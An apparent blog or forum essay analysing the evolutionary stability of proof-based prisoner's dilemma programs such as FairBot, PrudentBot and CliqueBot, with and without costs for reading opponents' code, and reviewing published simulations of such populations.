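Most of the population defects for a while, but FairBots then take over almost completely. Step 3 is therefore right that DefectBots spread, but step 4 does not follow. The population would first have to lose all its FairBots, and selection alone does not cause that in this model.

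### Why drift needs a small population

The objection also leaves out selection against CooperateBots while they accumulate. In a large population, mutation keeps producing DefectBots too, and even a few of them make CooperateBots slightly less successful than FairBots.

Suppose each FairBot mutates into a CooperateBot at a small rate m, and each CooperateBot or FairBot mutates into a DefectBot at the same rate. While CooperateBots are in the minority, selection removes DefectBots at a rate of f − c, so their share settles at about m/(f − c). The DefectBots reduce the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots at a rate of d, and mutation raises it at a rate of m/c. These effects balance when

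m/(f − c) = m/c,

so f = 2c. CooperateBots then make up about one-third of the population and FairBots about two-thirds.

If mutations to CooperateBot are k times as common as mutations to DefectBot, the CooperateBots' share settles at k/(2k + 1). With k = 10 this is 48%, and it stays below one half however large k is. As CooperateBots approach half the population, selection against DefectBots weakens, so DefectBots become more common and reduce the CooperateBots' share. But k may well be less than 1, because a FairBot with a broken proof search would probably never find a proof and so would defect against everyone. With k = 0.1, CooperateBots make up only 8%.

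This balance requires a steady supply of DefectBots. When k = 1, their share is about 3m, so a population of N programs contains about 3mN of them on average. If mN is much less than 1, there are usually no DefectBots, and the CooperateBots' share can drift freely. Whether a population counts as "small" therefore depends on the mutation rate. A population of 1,000 is small if only one program in a million mutates per generation.

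### Universal defection is not secure

Even if drift does eliminate the FairBots and DefectBots then replace the CooperateBots, DefectBot is not evolutionarily stable when reading source code doesn't reduce payoffs, although the commenter calls universal defection stable. Against a DefectBot, a FairBot and a DefectBot both get 1. Against a FairBot, a FairBot gets 2 and a DefectBot gets 1. In a population with a share f of FairBots and the rest DefectBots, a FairBot therefore earns 1 + f and a DefectBot earns 1.

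In Nakayama's comparison of CliqueBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, only CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable. In the model that links two games, by contrast, the cooperative strategies that keep defectors out cannot invade a population of defectors.

A single FairBot has no other FairBot to cooperate with, so at first it has no advantage over the DefectBots and can spread only by chance. In a population of 100, each step copies one program, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces a random program. The table shows how likely a single mutant is to take over.

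| Existing population | Mutant | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| FairBots | CooperateBot | 1% |
| FairBots | DefectBot | practically zero |
| CooperateBots | FairBot | 1% |
| CooperateBots | DefectBot | 34% |
| DefectBots | FairBot | 7% |
| DefectBots | CooperateBot | 0 |

A population can go from FairBots to CooperateBots to DefectBots, as the commenter says, but it then returns to FairBots. Suppose that mutations are so rare that each mutant type takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears, and that a mutant is equally likely to be either of the other two types. Over a long period, the population then consists of FairBots about 86% of the time, DefectBots 12% and CooperateBots 2%. These assumptions favour the objection, because no DefectBots appear while the number of CooperateBots is drifting. In a population of 10,000, with mutations still that rare, the population consists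 of DefectBots only about 1% of the time.

The assumption that FairBots appear as often as the other types is much less safe. FairBot is a complicated program, while DefectBot needs only one instruction. If the two simple programs produce FairBots a tenth as often as they produce each other, a population of 100 consists of DefectBots 57% of the time. If they produce FairBots a hundredth as often, the figure is 93%. So whether cooperation lasts in a small population depends partly on how easily it can arise again after disappearing.

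If reading source code carries no penalty, a population that can produce CliqueBots by mutation will eventually settle on a clique. A CliqueBot is as likely as a FairBot to take over from DefectBots, and a population of CliqueBots almost never changes again. Defection is therefore temporary, whereas the commenter treats it as the permanent outcome and a clique as a lucky exception.

### PrudentBots that turn into FairBots

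PrudentBots give CooperateBots no chance to accumulate. A CooperateBot gets 0 from a PrudentBot, while the PrudentBot gets 3. If p is the share of PrudentBots and everyone else is a FairBot or a CooperateBot, the average payoffs are:

| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 − 2p |
| FairBot | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 + c |

PrudentBots therefore do better than FairBots whenever there are any CooperateBots, and even a few PrudentBots make CooperateBots do worse than FairBots. For example, under the replicator dynamics, a population that starts with 40% CooperateBots, 59% FairBots and 1% PrudentBots ends with no CooperateBots, 74% FairBots and 26% PrudentBots.

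Once the CooperateBots are gone, PrudentBots and FairBots all cooperate with one another and earn 2, so selection no longer favours PrudentBot's extra test. The commenter is right that a population of PrudentBots can drift back into one of FairBots. But CooperateBots can drift upwards only after the PrudentBots have almost disappeared, because until then any increase in CooperateBots gives the remaining PrudentBots an advantage.

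Adding PrudentBots to the small-population model makes universal defection much rarer. With 100 programs and equally common mutations to all four types, the population spends its time as follows:

| Population | Without PrudentBots | With PrudentBots |
|---|---|---|
| All PrudentBots | – | 62% |
| All FairBots | 86% | 36% |
| All DefectBots | 12% | 1.2% |
| All CooperateBots | 2% | 0.5% |

PrudentBots are the most common type because they often take over from CooperateBots before DefectBots appear. Most of the time they have no advantage over FairBots, and the two types replace each other by drift alone.

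Selection also removes some of the odd programs that stop PrudentBot from being optimal. Another commenter on the announcement argued that TrollBots would almost disappear from nearly any diverse starting population. TrollBot scores 1 against FairBot, PrudentBot and copies of itself, so it soon dies out among PrudentBots and FairBots, which score 2 against one another.

### JustBots among PrudentBots

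JustBot is a harder case and supports the commenter's claim that PrudentBots leave other exploitable programs unpunished. Because JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot, it cooperates with PrudentBots and its own copies, and always gets 2. JustBots can therefore become more common by drift in a population of PrudentBots, as CooperateBots can among FairBots.

Barasz and colleagues may be right that JustBots are unlikely among programs that people design, but a single copying error can produce one. FairBot uses a stored copy of its instructions to reconstruct its own text. If an error adds a harmless space to the instructions but not to the stored copy, the mutant reconstructs the original FairBot's text instead of its own. It then searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with that FairBot, which is JustBot's rule.

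The exploiter in this case is the program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text. Call it the recogniser. The payoffs are as follows, with the row program's payoff first:

| | PrudentBot | JustBot | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **JustBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Recogniser** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let j be the share of JustBots in a population of PrudentBots. A rare recogniser earns 3j + (1 − j) = 1 + 2j, while the other two types earn about 2, so the recogniser spreads only if JustBots make up more than half the population. The same threshold applies to DefectBots exploiting CooperateBots, because the payoffs have the same structure.

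But JustBots are more likely to reach it. Even rare DefectBots hold CooperateBots back, but they do not hold JustBots back, because JustBot defects against DefectBot. Only recognisers, or programs like them, make JustBots earn less than PrudentBots. Mutation should produce far fewer recognisers than DefectBots, because a recogniser has to contain all of FairBot's text. JustBots could therefore drift freely for a long time, even in a population large enough to keep CooperateBots under control.

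If JustBots replaced all the PrudentBots, the first recogniser would score 3 against every opponent, while the JustBots would score 2 against each other. Recognisers would probably take over, and they would then defect against one another and score 1 each. The commenter's whole sequence would then have happened without any CooperateBots.

The recognisers' success would not be secure either. They cooperate with the original FairBot, which can prove this and cooperates back. A single FairBot mutant would earn 2 against each recogniser, while the recognisers earned only 1 against each other, so it would not need the luck that a FairBot needs among DefectBots. A PrudentBot mutant would need that luck, because it gets only 1 against a recogniser.

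The result also depends on whether the JustBots drift among PrudentBots or the original FairBots. A recogniser gets 2 from a FairBot and 3 from a JustBot, so among FairBots it gains from even a small number of JustBots. If r is the share of recognisers, they earn j − r more than FairBots, while JustBots earn 2r less than FairBots. Recognisers therefore spread while they are rarer than JustBots, reduce the JustBots' share, and then decline themselves. They protect a population of FairBots from JustBots much as PrudentBots protect it from CooperateBots.

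### What it would take for defection to win

The commenter is right that neither FairBot nor PrudentBot punishes every exploitable mutant, so neither is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. But when reading source code is free, this weakness leads to universal defection only under further conditions. An exploitable type has to drift past half the population, which can happen only if the mutations that would expose it are rare. The remaining cooperators that can defend themselves then have to disappear by chance. For defection to last, mutation must also seldom produce FairBots, PrudentBots or CliqueBots.

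This argument depends on FairBots and CooperateBots earning the same when there are no defectors. If reading an opponent's code reduced a bot's payoff even slightly, CooperateBots would earn more than FairBots in such a population. They would then spread by selection in a population of any size, without needing drift.

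## What changes when reading the opponent has a cost

One model of costly reading, published online as a first draft, subtracts a small amount ε from a program's payoff for each level of its reasoning, regardless of the opponent. CooperateBot and DefectBot don't search for proofs, so their deduction is zero. FairBot's is ε, and PrudentBot's is 2ε because its test of how the opponent plays against DefectBot assumes that PA is consistent, which puts one provability operator (box) inside another. The table shows the row program's payoff after this deduction.

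| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 − ε | 1 − ε | 2 − ε | 2 − ε |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 − 2ε | 1 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε |

### The chain of best replies

The largest entry in each column marks the best reply to that column's program. As long as ε is below 1, the best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which has the lowest reading cost of the programs PrudentBot cooperates with. The best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, which gets the same cooperation without the cost of reading. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and the best reply to DefectBot is also DefectBot. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium among these four programs when neither player randomises.

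The model's author believes that this holds for all modal agents but has not proved it. Part of the argument is easy. A player who is being exploited would switch to DefectBot, and two players who defect against each other would each gain by dropping their reasoning, so any other pure equilibrium must involve mutual cooperation. To rule that out, the author would need to show that some program that reasons less could always get the same cooperation.

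Costs also reverse the earlier result that FairBots win in populations of CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots when reading is free. Let c, d and f be the three types' respective shares. A FairBot now earns d − ε more than a CooperateBot, so it earns less whenever d < ε. All three types earn the same when c = 1/2 − ε, d = ε and f = 1/2, but this mixture is unstable. Under the replicator dynamics, the population cycles from FairBots to CooperateBots to DefectBots, and the cycles widen until too few FairBots are left to recover. For any ε between 0 and 1/2, almost every starting mixture ends in universal defection.

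### A mixture that keeps cooperation going

PrudentBots change this outcome because they earn extra from CooperateBots. If p is the share of PrudentBots and there are no DefectBots, the average payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 2 − 2p
- FairBot: 2 − ε
- PrudentBot: 2 + c − 2ε

CooperateBots and FairBots earn the same when the share of PrudentBots, p, is ε/2, and FairBots and PrudentBots earn the same when the share of CooperateBots, c, is ε. FairBots make up the remaining 1 − 3ε/2. All three programs then earn 2 − ε, the same as FairBots earn in a population of their own. A DefectBot would earn 1 + 2c = 1 + 2ε, which is less than 2 − ε as long as ε is below 1/3.

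With ε = 0.1, the population is 10% CooperateBots, 5% PrudentBots and 85% FairBots:

| Program | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 × 0.95 | 1.9 |
| FairBot | 2 − 0.1 | 1.9 |
| PrudentBot | 3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.90 − 0.2 | 1.9 |
| DefectBot | 3 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 | 1.2 |

This result surprised the model's author, who had expected universal defection. A CooperateBot leaves it to others to punish defectors, and a FairBot leaves it to others to punish CooperateBots. PrudentBot's gains from exploiting CooperateBots cover its extra cost, so the chain of punishers stops with it instead of continuing without end to bots that punish FairBots, and so on.

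The four programs have two other equilibria when ε is below 1/4. One is universal defection. The other is a mix of DefectBots and a share ε of FairBots, where each program earns 1. A reader of the model found a further equilibrium for ε between 1/4 and 1/3, where all four programs are present and each earns 1 + 2ε.

Something similar happens in a trust game in which Alice can pay to simulate Bob's program before she relies on it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that Alice is tempted to save the cost and trust Bob without simulating, and that Bob may expect this and submit a program that defects. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes a version in which simulation costs $2,000. In equilibrium, Alice sometimes trusts and sometimes simulates, while Bob sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. Simulating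 is worth the cost only if Bob sometimes defects. The mixture of programs needs some CooperateBots for the same reason, because without them reading the opponent would not be worth its cost.

### Why no other modal agent does better

The mixture provably remains an equilibrium when players may submit any modal agent. No modal agent earns more than 2 − ε against the mixture, so no player can gain by switching.

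The only agents with no levels of reasoning are CooperateBot and DefectBot. Among agents with two or more levels, none can beat PrudentBot, which already gets 3 from CooperateBots and 2 from all other agents. The remaining candidates are agents with one level, which would have to defect against CooperateBot and still reach mutual cooperation with FairBot.

An agent with one level of reasoning can't defect against CooperateBot and still get FairBot to cooperate. At world 0 in the chain of worlds, FairBot cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does. At world 1, the agent responds only to what its opponent does at world 0, so it treats FairBot and CooperateBot alike. Its action against CooperateBot stays the same from world 1 onward, so if it defects against CooperateBot, it also defects against FairBot at world 1. PA then can't prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot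 defects.

For example, the altered PrudentBot that uses plain PA for both searches incurs the cost of only one level, but FairBot and the original PrudentBot no longer cooperate with it. In the mixture with ε = 0.1, it would earn 3 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 − 0.1 = 1.1, even less than DefectBot earns.

The proof doesn't cover programs that compare texts, and one of these, the recogniser, does better. It cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, and gets 3 from CooperateBots, 2 from FairBots and 1 from PrudentBots. If comparing texts lowers its payoff by 0.10, as much as one level of reasoning does, it averages 0.30 + 1.70 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 1.95, so it would spread.

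This need not end cooperation, because recognisers can replace PrudentBots as the programs that exploit CooperateBots. In a population with 5% CooperateBots, 5% recognisers and 90% FairBots, all three earn 1.9, while a PrudentBot would earn 1.8 and a DefectBot 1.1. Some other program that reads texts might disrupt this mixture.

### Cycles around the mixture

The cooperative mixture is an equilibrium, but a population that leaves it slightly does not return. In the model's original simulations, the population spiralled outwards very slowly, but the instability was not proved. It follows from the replicator equations, which show that deviations close to the mixture grow at a rate of ε²/4. With ε = 0.1, each turn of the spiral is about 19% wider than the one before, and with ε = 0.01 it is less than 2% wider.

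The author also simulated populations that started far from the mixture, with all four programs present. When ε was small, almost all of them went into a large cycle instead of ending in defection:

1. FairBots make up nearly the whole population, and CooperateBots slowly increase because they save ε.
2. Once CooperateBots are common, PrudentBots spread by exploiting them.
3. Once CooperateBots are rare again, FairBots replace PrudentBots because they also save ε.

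FairBots dominate for most of the cycle because CooperateBots gain on them slowly. When the cycle is large, the equations imply that FairBots make up almost the whole population for a fraction 1 − ε of each cycle. DefectBots gain only while CooperateBots are common, and over a full cycle they lose far more than they gain. In the simulations, the range of starting populations that ended in universal defection shrank as ε decreased.

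In a second simulation, programs arrived one at a time, and each permanently became whichever type would earn the most against the existing population. No newcomer became a DefectBot unless there were very few FairBots and PrudentBots at the start. Given the payoffs, DefectBot can be the best of the four choices only if FairBots and PrudentBots together make up at most 2ε of the population, while CooperateBot can be the best only if they make up at least 1 − 2ε. Newcomers therefore stop choosing CooperateBot long before DefectBot could be the best choice.

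### What mutation would change

The first simulation has no mutation and lets a program's share of the population shrink without limit. When almost all the population is FairBots, CooperateBots grow at a rate of ε and PrudentBots decline at the same rate. So while CooperateBots grow from one in a million to a large part of the population, PrudentBots become about a million times rarer. A real population of 100,000 would probably have none left by then. DefectBots could then take over from the CooperateBots, as they do when the model has no PrudentBots.

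Mutation could prevent this by supplying new PrudentBots. Suppose that in each unit of time a fraction m of each type mutates into each of the other types. The cooperative mixture is then stable against small disturbances if m is above roughly ε³/6, because mutation pulls the population back faster than it spirals outwards. For ε = 0.1, this threshold is about one program in 6,000. That is a fairly low rate, but mutation would have to produce something as complicated as PrudentBot that often.

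Rare mutation has the opposite effect. The next table shows the share of time that the population consists entirely of DefectBots in the same small-population model as before, with 100 programs and very rare mutations.

| Cost per level | Without PrudentBots | With PrudentBots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 36% |

A cost of 0.01 hardly matters at this size, because chance outweighs such a small difference in payoff. A cost of 0.1 matters a great deal, and more so in larger populations. With 1,000 programs and mutations just as rare, the population spends more than 99% of its time in universal defection, even when PrudentBots can appear.

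### How many FairBots it takes to leave defection

Universal defection lasts so long in this case because FairBots need a minimum share to spread. In a population of DefectBots with a share f of FairBots, a FairBot earns

f(2 − ε) + (1 − f)(1 − ε) = 1 + f − ε,

and a DefectBot earns 1. FairBots therefore spread only if f is above ε. When reading is free the threshold is zero. With ε = 0.1, they have to exceed 10% of the population before selection favours them. PrudentBots on their own would have to exceed 2ε, or 20%. CooperateBots make it harder, because they feed the DefectBots: if they have a share c, FairBots need more than c + ε.

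In a small population, FairBots can pass the threshold by chance. With 100 programs and ε = 0.1, a single FairBot has a 2.6% chance of taking over from DefectBots, compared with 7% when reading is free. With 1,000 programs, the chance is about 1 in 15,000, compared with about 1 in 40.

Economists have found the same pattern in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when strategies are penalized for needing more internal states. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) has the strongest result for defection. Even if complexity only breaks ties between strategies that earn the same, the machine that always defects is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Volij also considers players who each observe a small sample of the population and choose a best reply to it from machines of limited size. With probability 1, they all end up defecting.

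His reasoning about samples also applies to the four programs here. Sooner or later, every player will happen to choose the same program, and best replies then lead down the chain to DefectBot, which nobody has a reason to leave. But in a large, mixed population this could take an extremely long time. The newcomers in the second simulation avoid this outcome because they respond to the whole population rather than to a sample.

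Evolutionary stability is also a poor guide to how often a population cooperates. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) finds that always defecting is the only evolutionarily stable strategy whenever complexity has a cost, however small. Yet in the paper's simulations, cooperation increases as the cost falls from 0.1 to 0.001, approaching the level seen without costs. When the cost is tiny, a slightly more complex mutant is almost neutral, so it can become common by chance, which then lets cooperators spread. For a fixed cost, larger populations cooperate less, as in the calculations for FairBots.

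Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, study a model with only three strategies, in which a small amount is deducted from tit for tat's payoff. When the population is finite and mutation occurs, it cycles from defection to tit for tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, and it can spend nearly all its time at tit for tat.

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that the model of Imhof and colleagues unfairly favours cooperation because two of its three strategies are cooperative. When selection is weak, this alone makes cooperation common. The program model has three programs that can cooperate and only one that always defects, so the same criticism applies to simulations that use just these four. The criticism doesn't affect the proof that no modal agent can gain against the mixture.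 Duclaux and colleagues simulate larger sets of programs, but without costs or mutation.

### Costs that depend on the search

A fixed cost per level is a crude measure of the work a program does. Readers of the model suggested making the cost depend on the length of the proof, on the time needed to find and check it, or on the length of the opponent's code. If it depended on code length, FairBot would have a lower cost for reading CooperateBot than for reading another FairBot.

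If the cost depends on search time, a search that fails, as it does against DefectBot, will usually cost more than one that succeeds. Suppose a FairBot pays s when it finds a proof and a larger amount L when it doesn't. FairBots then spread among DefectBots only if

f > L / (1 + L − s).

With s = 0.01, the threshold is about 9% when L = 0.1 and about 50% when L = 1. In a population of FairBots, searches succeed, so a CooperateBot saves only s, or 0.01, by not searching. These costs therefore make it harder for a population to move away from defection, but they erode cooperation among FairBots more slowly than a flat charge of L would.

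Failed searches could greatly reduce a player's payoff. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, multiplies the payoff by a number δ slightly below 1 for each step the player's program takes, and suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². A search through all strings of ten characters takes at least 10²⁰ steps, which would reduce the payoff to practically nothing. A FairBot in this model would have to stop searching early if it could not quickly prove that its opponent would cooperate.

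Matching texts takes much less computation, and Fortnow proves that programs that do this can still sustain cooperation. With the standard payoffs, two CliqueBots would each earn more than 1 even if the comparison took 600 billion steps. A CooperateBot avoids the comparison but loses the benefit, because CliqueBots defect against it. If the comparison lowers a program's payoff by k, where k is below 1, CliqueBots in a population of their own kind each earn 2 − k, while a rare mutant earns at most 1. CliqueBot therefore remains evolutionarily stable, although CliqueBots, like FairBots, now need a minimum share of the population, k, to spread among DefectBots.

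## What simulated populations have shown

The calculations so far use a few hand-picked programs. Two published studies let selection act on other sets of players. Duclaux and colleagues simulate programs that search for proofs, the case the objection is about, but their populations have no mutation. Topper includes mutation but replaces source code with an imperfect signal of each agent's type.

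### Eight programs with full access to code

Duclaux and colleagues worked out the result of every pairing of eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. These payoffs favour cooperation a little more than the standard ones, because defecting still gains a player 1 but the other player's cooperation is worth 3 instead of 2. The last column gives the payoffs against DupocBot, with DupocBot's payoff listed first.

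| Program | Rule | Against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 2, 2 |
| DefectBot | Always defects | 0, 0 |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do to CooperateBot | 2, 2 |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot | 3, −1 (open) |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0, 0 |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent | 3, −1 (open) |
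| DupocBot | Cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates | 2, 2 |
| CupodBot | Defects if it proves that the opponent defects | 3, −1 |

The two open entries depend on the bounded consistency problem. The main results assume that the proofs DupocBot would need are too long, so it defects and gets 3. If the proofs are short enough, both entries become 2, 2.

The equilibria form three groups. In the first, described earlier, every program cooperates and DupocBots make up at least 1/9 of the population. In the second, no program cooperates, and the population consists of DefectBots, with or without OBots. The third is a single mixture of one-half CooperateBots, one-third OBots and one-sixth EBots, in which each program averages 1.5 and 11 out of 18 games end in mutual cooperation. DupocBots can easily invade this mixture because a DupocBot also averages 1.5 against it and gets 2 whenever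 it meets another DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting mixtures at random, with every mixture equally likely, and applied the replicator dynamics to see which group a population would reach. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.4% of starting mixtures would end anywhere else.

Because the starting mixtures were random, this mainly tests populations that start out well mixed. Each program begins with one-eighth of the population on average. Given how the mixtures were drawn, only about eight of the 1,000 random starts should have a majority of DefectBots, and only about seven should have fewer than one DupocBot per thousand programs. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a few DupocBots could spread among defectors.

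García and Traulsen's criticism of small strategy sets also applies, since only one of the eight programs always defects. Duclaux and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with other sets:

| Programs | Starts that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| The eight without CupodBot | 100% |
| The original eight | 100% |
| The eight plus two "troll" programs | 97.5% |
| Those ten plus CIMCIC and its mirror image | 100% |
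| The original eight, if the open proofs are short enough | 95.9% |

One of the trolls, DupocTrollBot, cooperates with every program except DupocBot. DefectBot scores 3 against it and DupocBot scores 0, so the troll helps defectors and holds back the program that would resist them. The troll also cooperates with CIMCIC, and every population that includes CIMCIC reaches full cooperation again.

### Populations that stay at defection

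Nearly all the populations that failed to reach full cooperation were still in universal defection when the simulations stopped, after a billion units of the model's time. This is not because DefectBots beat DupocBots. In a population of DefectBots with a small share f of DupocBots, a DefectBot averages 0 and a DupocBot averages 2f, so the DupocBots grow, but only at a rate of

df/dt ≈ 2f².

Starting from a share f, they take about 1/(2f) units of time to become common. If they are still rare after a billion units, their share must have fallen below about one in two billion. Any real population of ordinary size would have lost them.

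Mutation would quickly move these populations away from defection. If one program in a million mutated into a DupocBot in each unit of time, DupocBots would take over after about 1,100 units, according to the same equation with that inflow added. Leaving out mutation therefore makes defection look more durable than it would be, at least if mutation can produce DupocBots.

### Why these results don't answer the objection

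Leaving out mutation also hides the process described in the objection. Some CooperateBots survived in 962 of the 1,000 final populations for the original eight programs, although Duclaux and colleagues count a program as surviving even if its share is only one in a million. In 955 of them, TitForTatBots survived as well. DupocBots survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%.

Let c, t and f be the final shares of CooperateBots, TitForTatBots and DupocBots. All three get 2 in every game. The payoff table shows what the two most dangerous newcomers would earn:

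- A DefectBot averages 3c, because only CooperateBots cooperate with it.
- An OBot averages 2c + 3t, because it cooperates with CooperateBots and exploits TitForTatBots.

Cooperation is safe as long as c is at most 2/3 and 2c + 3t is at most 2. OBot can exploit TitForTatBot because TitForTatBot checks how its opponent would treat CooperateBot, not how its opponent will treat TitForTatBot. JustBot has a similar weakness.

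The replicator dynamics stop here, but in a finite population the shares would drift. If no new mutants appeared, the probability that DupocBots would be the last type left would equal their share, which can be as low as 15%. If CooperateBots or TitForTatBots took over instead, the first DefectBot or OBot to appear would get 3 against them, while they would get only 2 against each other.

The objection starts from this kind of population, in which protected and unprotected cooperators do equally well. A steady supply of DefectBots and OBots might hold the unprotected types back, as DefectBots hold back CooperateBots in the calculations for large populations. The simulation can't show which effect would be stronger, because it doesn't include mutation or chance. It shows that selection can bring a mixed population to full cooperation, often with exploitable programs still present.

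Duclaux and colleagues also include no cost for complexity. Even a small cost would favour the CooperateBots in the final mixture.

The simulations include neither PrudentBot nor CliqueBot, though the paper discusses CliqueBot as an example of a program equilibrium. Adding CliqueBots would probably change which programs survive. In a population of only CliqueBots and DupocBots, each program gets 2 against its own type and 0 against the other, so whichever type starts with a majority takes over. Everyone would still end up cooperating, but in some runs the population would be all CliqueBots, and no mutant could enter it.

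*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* applies the same dynamics to programs written by language models. The programs play each other for ten rounds, so they can reward and punish without reading any code. Both cooperative and deceptive populations are stable.

### Programs with partial information

In another set of experiments, Duclaux and colleagues give each program only a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each of the eight programs. A program at distance d from the real opponent gets a weight of e^(−d/T), so programs more similar to the real opponent seem more likely. A higher T spreads the belief more evenly across the programs. One version measures the distance between two programs by how many of the eight programs they would treat differently, and the other by how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's.

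The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the information removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information. Narrowing the opponent down to two equally likely programs provides two of those three bits, so the transparency level is 67%.

Each program also has a caution level, and it cooperates if the probability that its opponent is a program it would normally cooperate with is at least that high. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

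| Caution | Distance measured by behaviour | Distance measured by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of transparency when distance depends on behaviour: 3% for a caution of 0.7, 13% to 15% for 0.8, and 34% to 37% for 0.9. In those ranges, populations kept cycling among CupodBots, DupocBots, EBots and TitForTatBots, and about a fifth of games ended in mutual cooperation.

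The change is sudden because a program always receives the same belief about the same opponent, so it either always cooperates with that opponent or never does. A small increase in transparency can switch it from one to the other. A program with a caution of 1 needs full transparency to cooperate because anything less leaves some probability that the opponent is a DefectBot.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a general result about programs that have too little information about each other. Suppose each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. Then, if neither player randomises, the only equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, just as it is without readable code.

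These thresholds are not always thresholds for proof-based cooperation. When distance depends on behaviour and T is 1, transparency is about 54%. A DupocBot that meets its copy then assigns these probabilities:

| Possible opponent | Probability |
|---|---|
| DupocBot | 67% |
| TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot | 9% each |
| DefectBot | 3% |
| EBot | 1% |
| CooperateBot and DBot | about 0.5% each |

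DupocBot would normally cooperate with another DupocBot, a TitForTatBot or a CooperateBot, and there is a 77% probability that its opponent is one of these. It cooperates with its copy when its caution is 0.7 but defects when its caution is 0.8, even though transparency is already above the 48% at which full cooperation becomes possible.

TitForTatBots make that cooperation possible. At this transparency and a caution of 0.8, a TitForTatBot is 86% confident that its copy is a program it should cooperate with, so two of them cooperate. They defect against OBot because it resembles DefectBot too closely, so OBot can no longer exploit them. Partial information can therefore protect a program from exploitation it would suffer under full information, and a population can cooperate fully even though its DupocBots would defect against each other.

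The simple thresholds also depend on the assumption about open matches. If the proofs are short enough, full cooperation still wins at high transparency, but cautious programs also reach it in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

### FDT agents that read a signal

Topper's simulation has 10,000 agents of three types: CooperateBots, DefectBots and FDT agents. The DefectBots stand in for causal decision theorists. The payoffs are 10, 7, 4 and 1, which are the standard payoffs multiplied by three, plus one.

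Each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type instead of reading its code. The signal is right 90% of the time and indicates each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. An FDT agent uses the signal and each type's share of the population to calculate the expected payoff of each action, assuming that any other FDT agent with the same signal will act the same way. In the first generation, it therefore cooperates if the signal is "FDT" and defects otherwise.

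If each type makes up a third of the population, the expected payoffs are:

| | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FDT agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT agent** | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| **DefectBot** | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

For example, two FDT agents both read the signal correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and then get 7 each. With probability 0.09 only the opponent reads it correctly, so the agent defects against a cooperator and gets 10. With the same probability the reverse happens and the agent gets 1. Both misread it with probability 0.01 and get 4. The average is

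0.81 × 7 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 6.70.

FDT agents do slightly worse than DefectBots against both of the simpler types, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake. Their whole advantage comes from meeting each other. If f is their share of the population and they follow the same rule, they average

2.4f − 0.15(1 − f)

more than DefectBots, so selection favours them once f is above 1/17, or about 6%.

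In each generation, the agents play 100 rounds with random partners. The simulation then copies 1% of them, more often those with high payoffs, and removes 1%, more often those with low payoffs. It also changes 0.1% to a random type. FDT agents came to dominate the population in the main run of 750 generations, and also did well in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs.

### How good the signal has to be

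Topper found that FDT agents needed a signal that was right about 65% of the time. At 60% or below, they always defected and did no better than DefectBots.

The figure follows from a short calculation. Suppose an agent receives the signal "FDT". Let q be the probability that the opponent is an FDT agent, and p the accuracy of the signal. If the opponent is an FDT agent that has also read the signal correctly, it will do whatever this agent does, so cooperating yields 7 instead of 4. In every other case, the opponent's action doesn't depend on this agent's, and cooperating yields 3 less than defecting. The agent should therefore cooperate if p × q is above 1/2.

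When the three types are equally common, q equals p, so FDT agents cooperate only if the signal is right more than 71% of the time. With a weaker signal, they start out defecting against everyone, as DefectBots do, and the two types together eliminate the CooperateBots. Once the population is half FDT agents and half DefectBots, a signal that is right 64% of the time is enough for FDT agents to start cooperating with each other.

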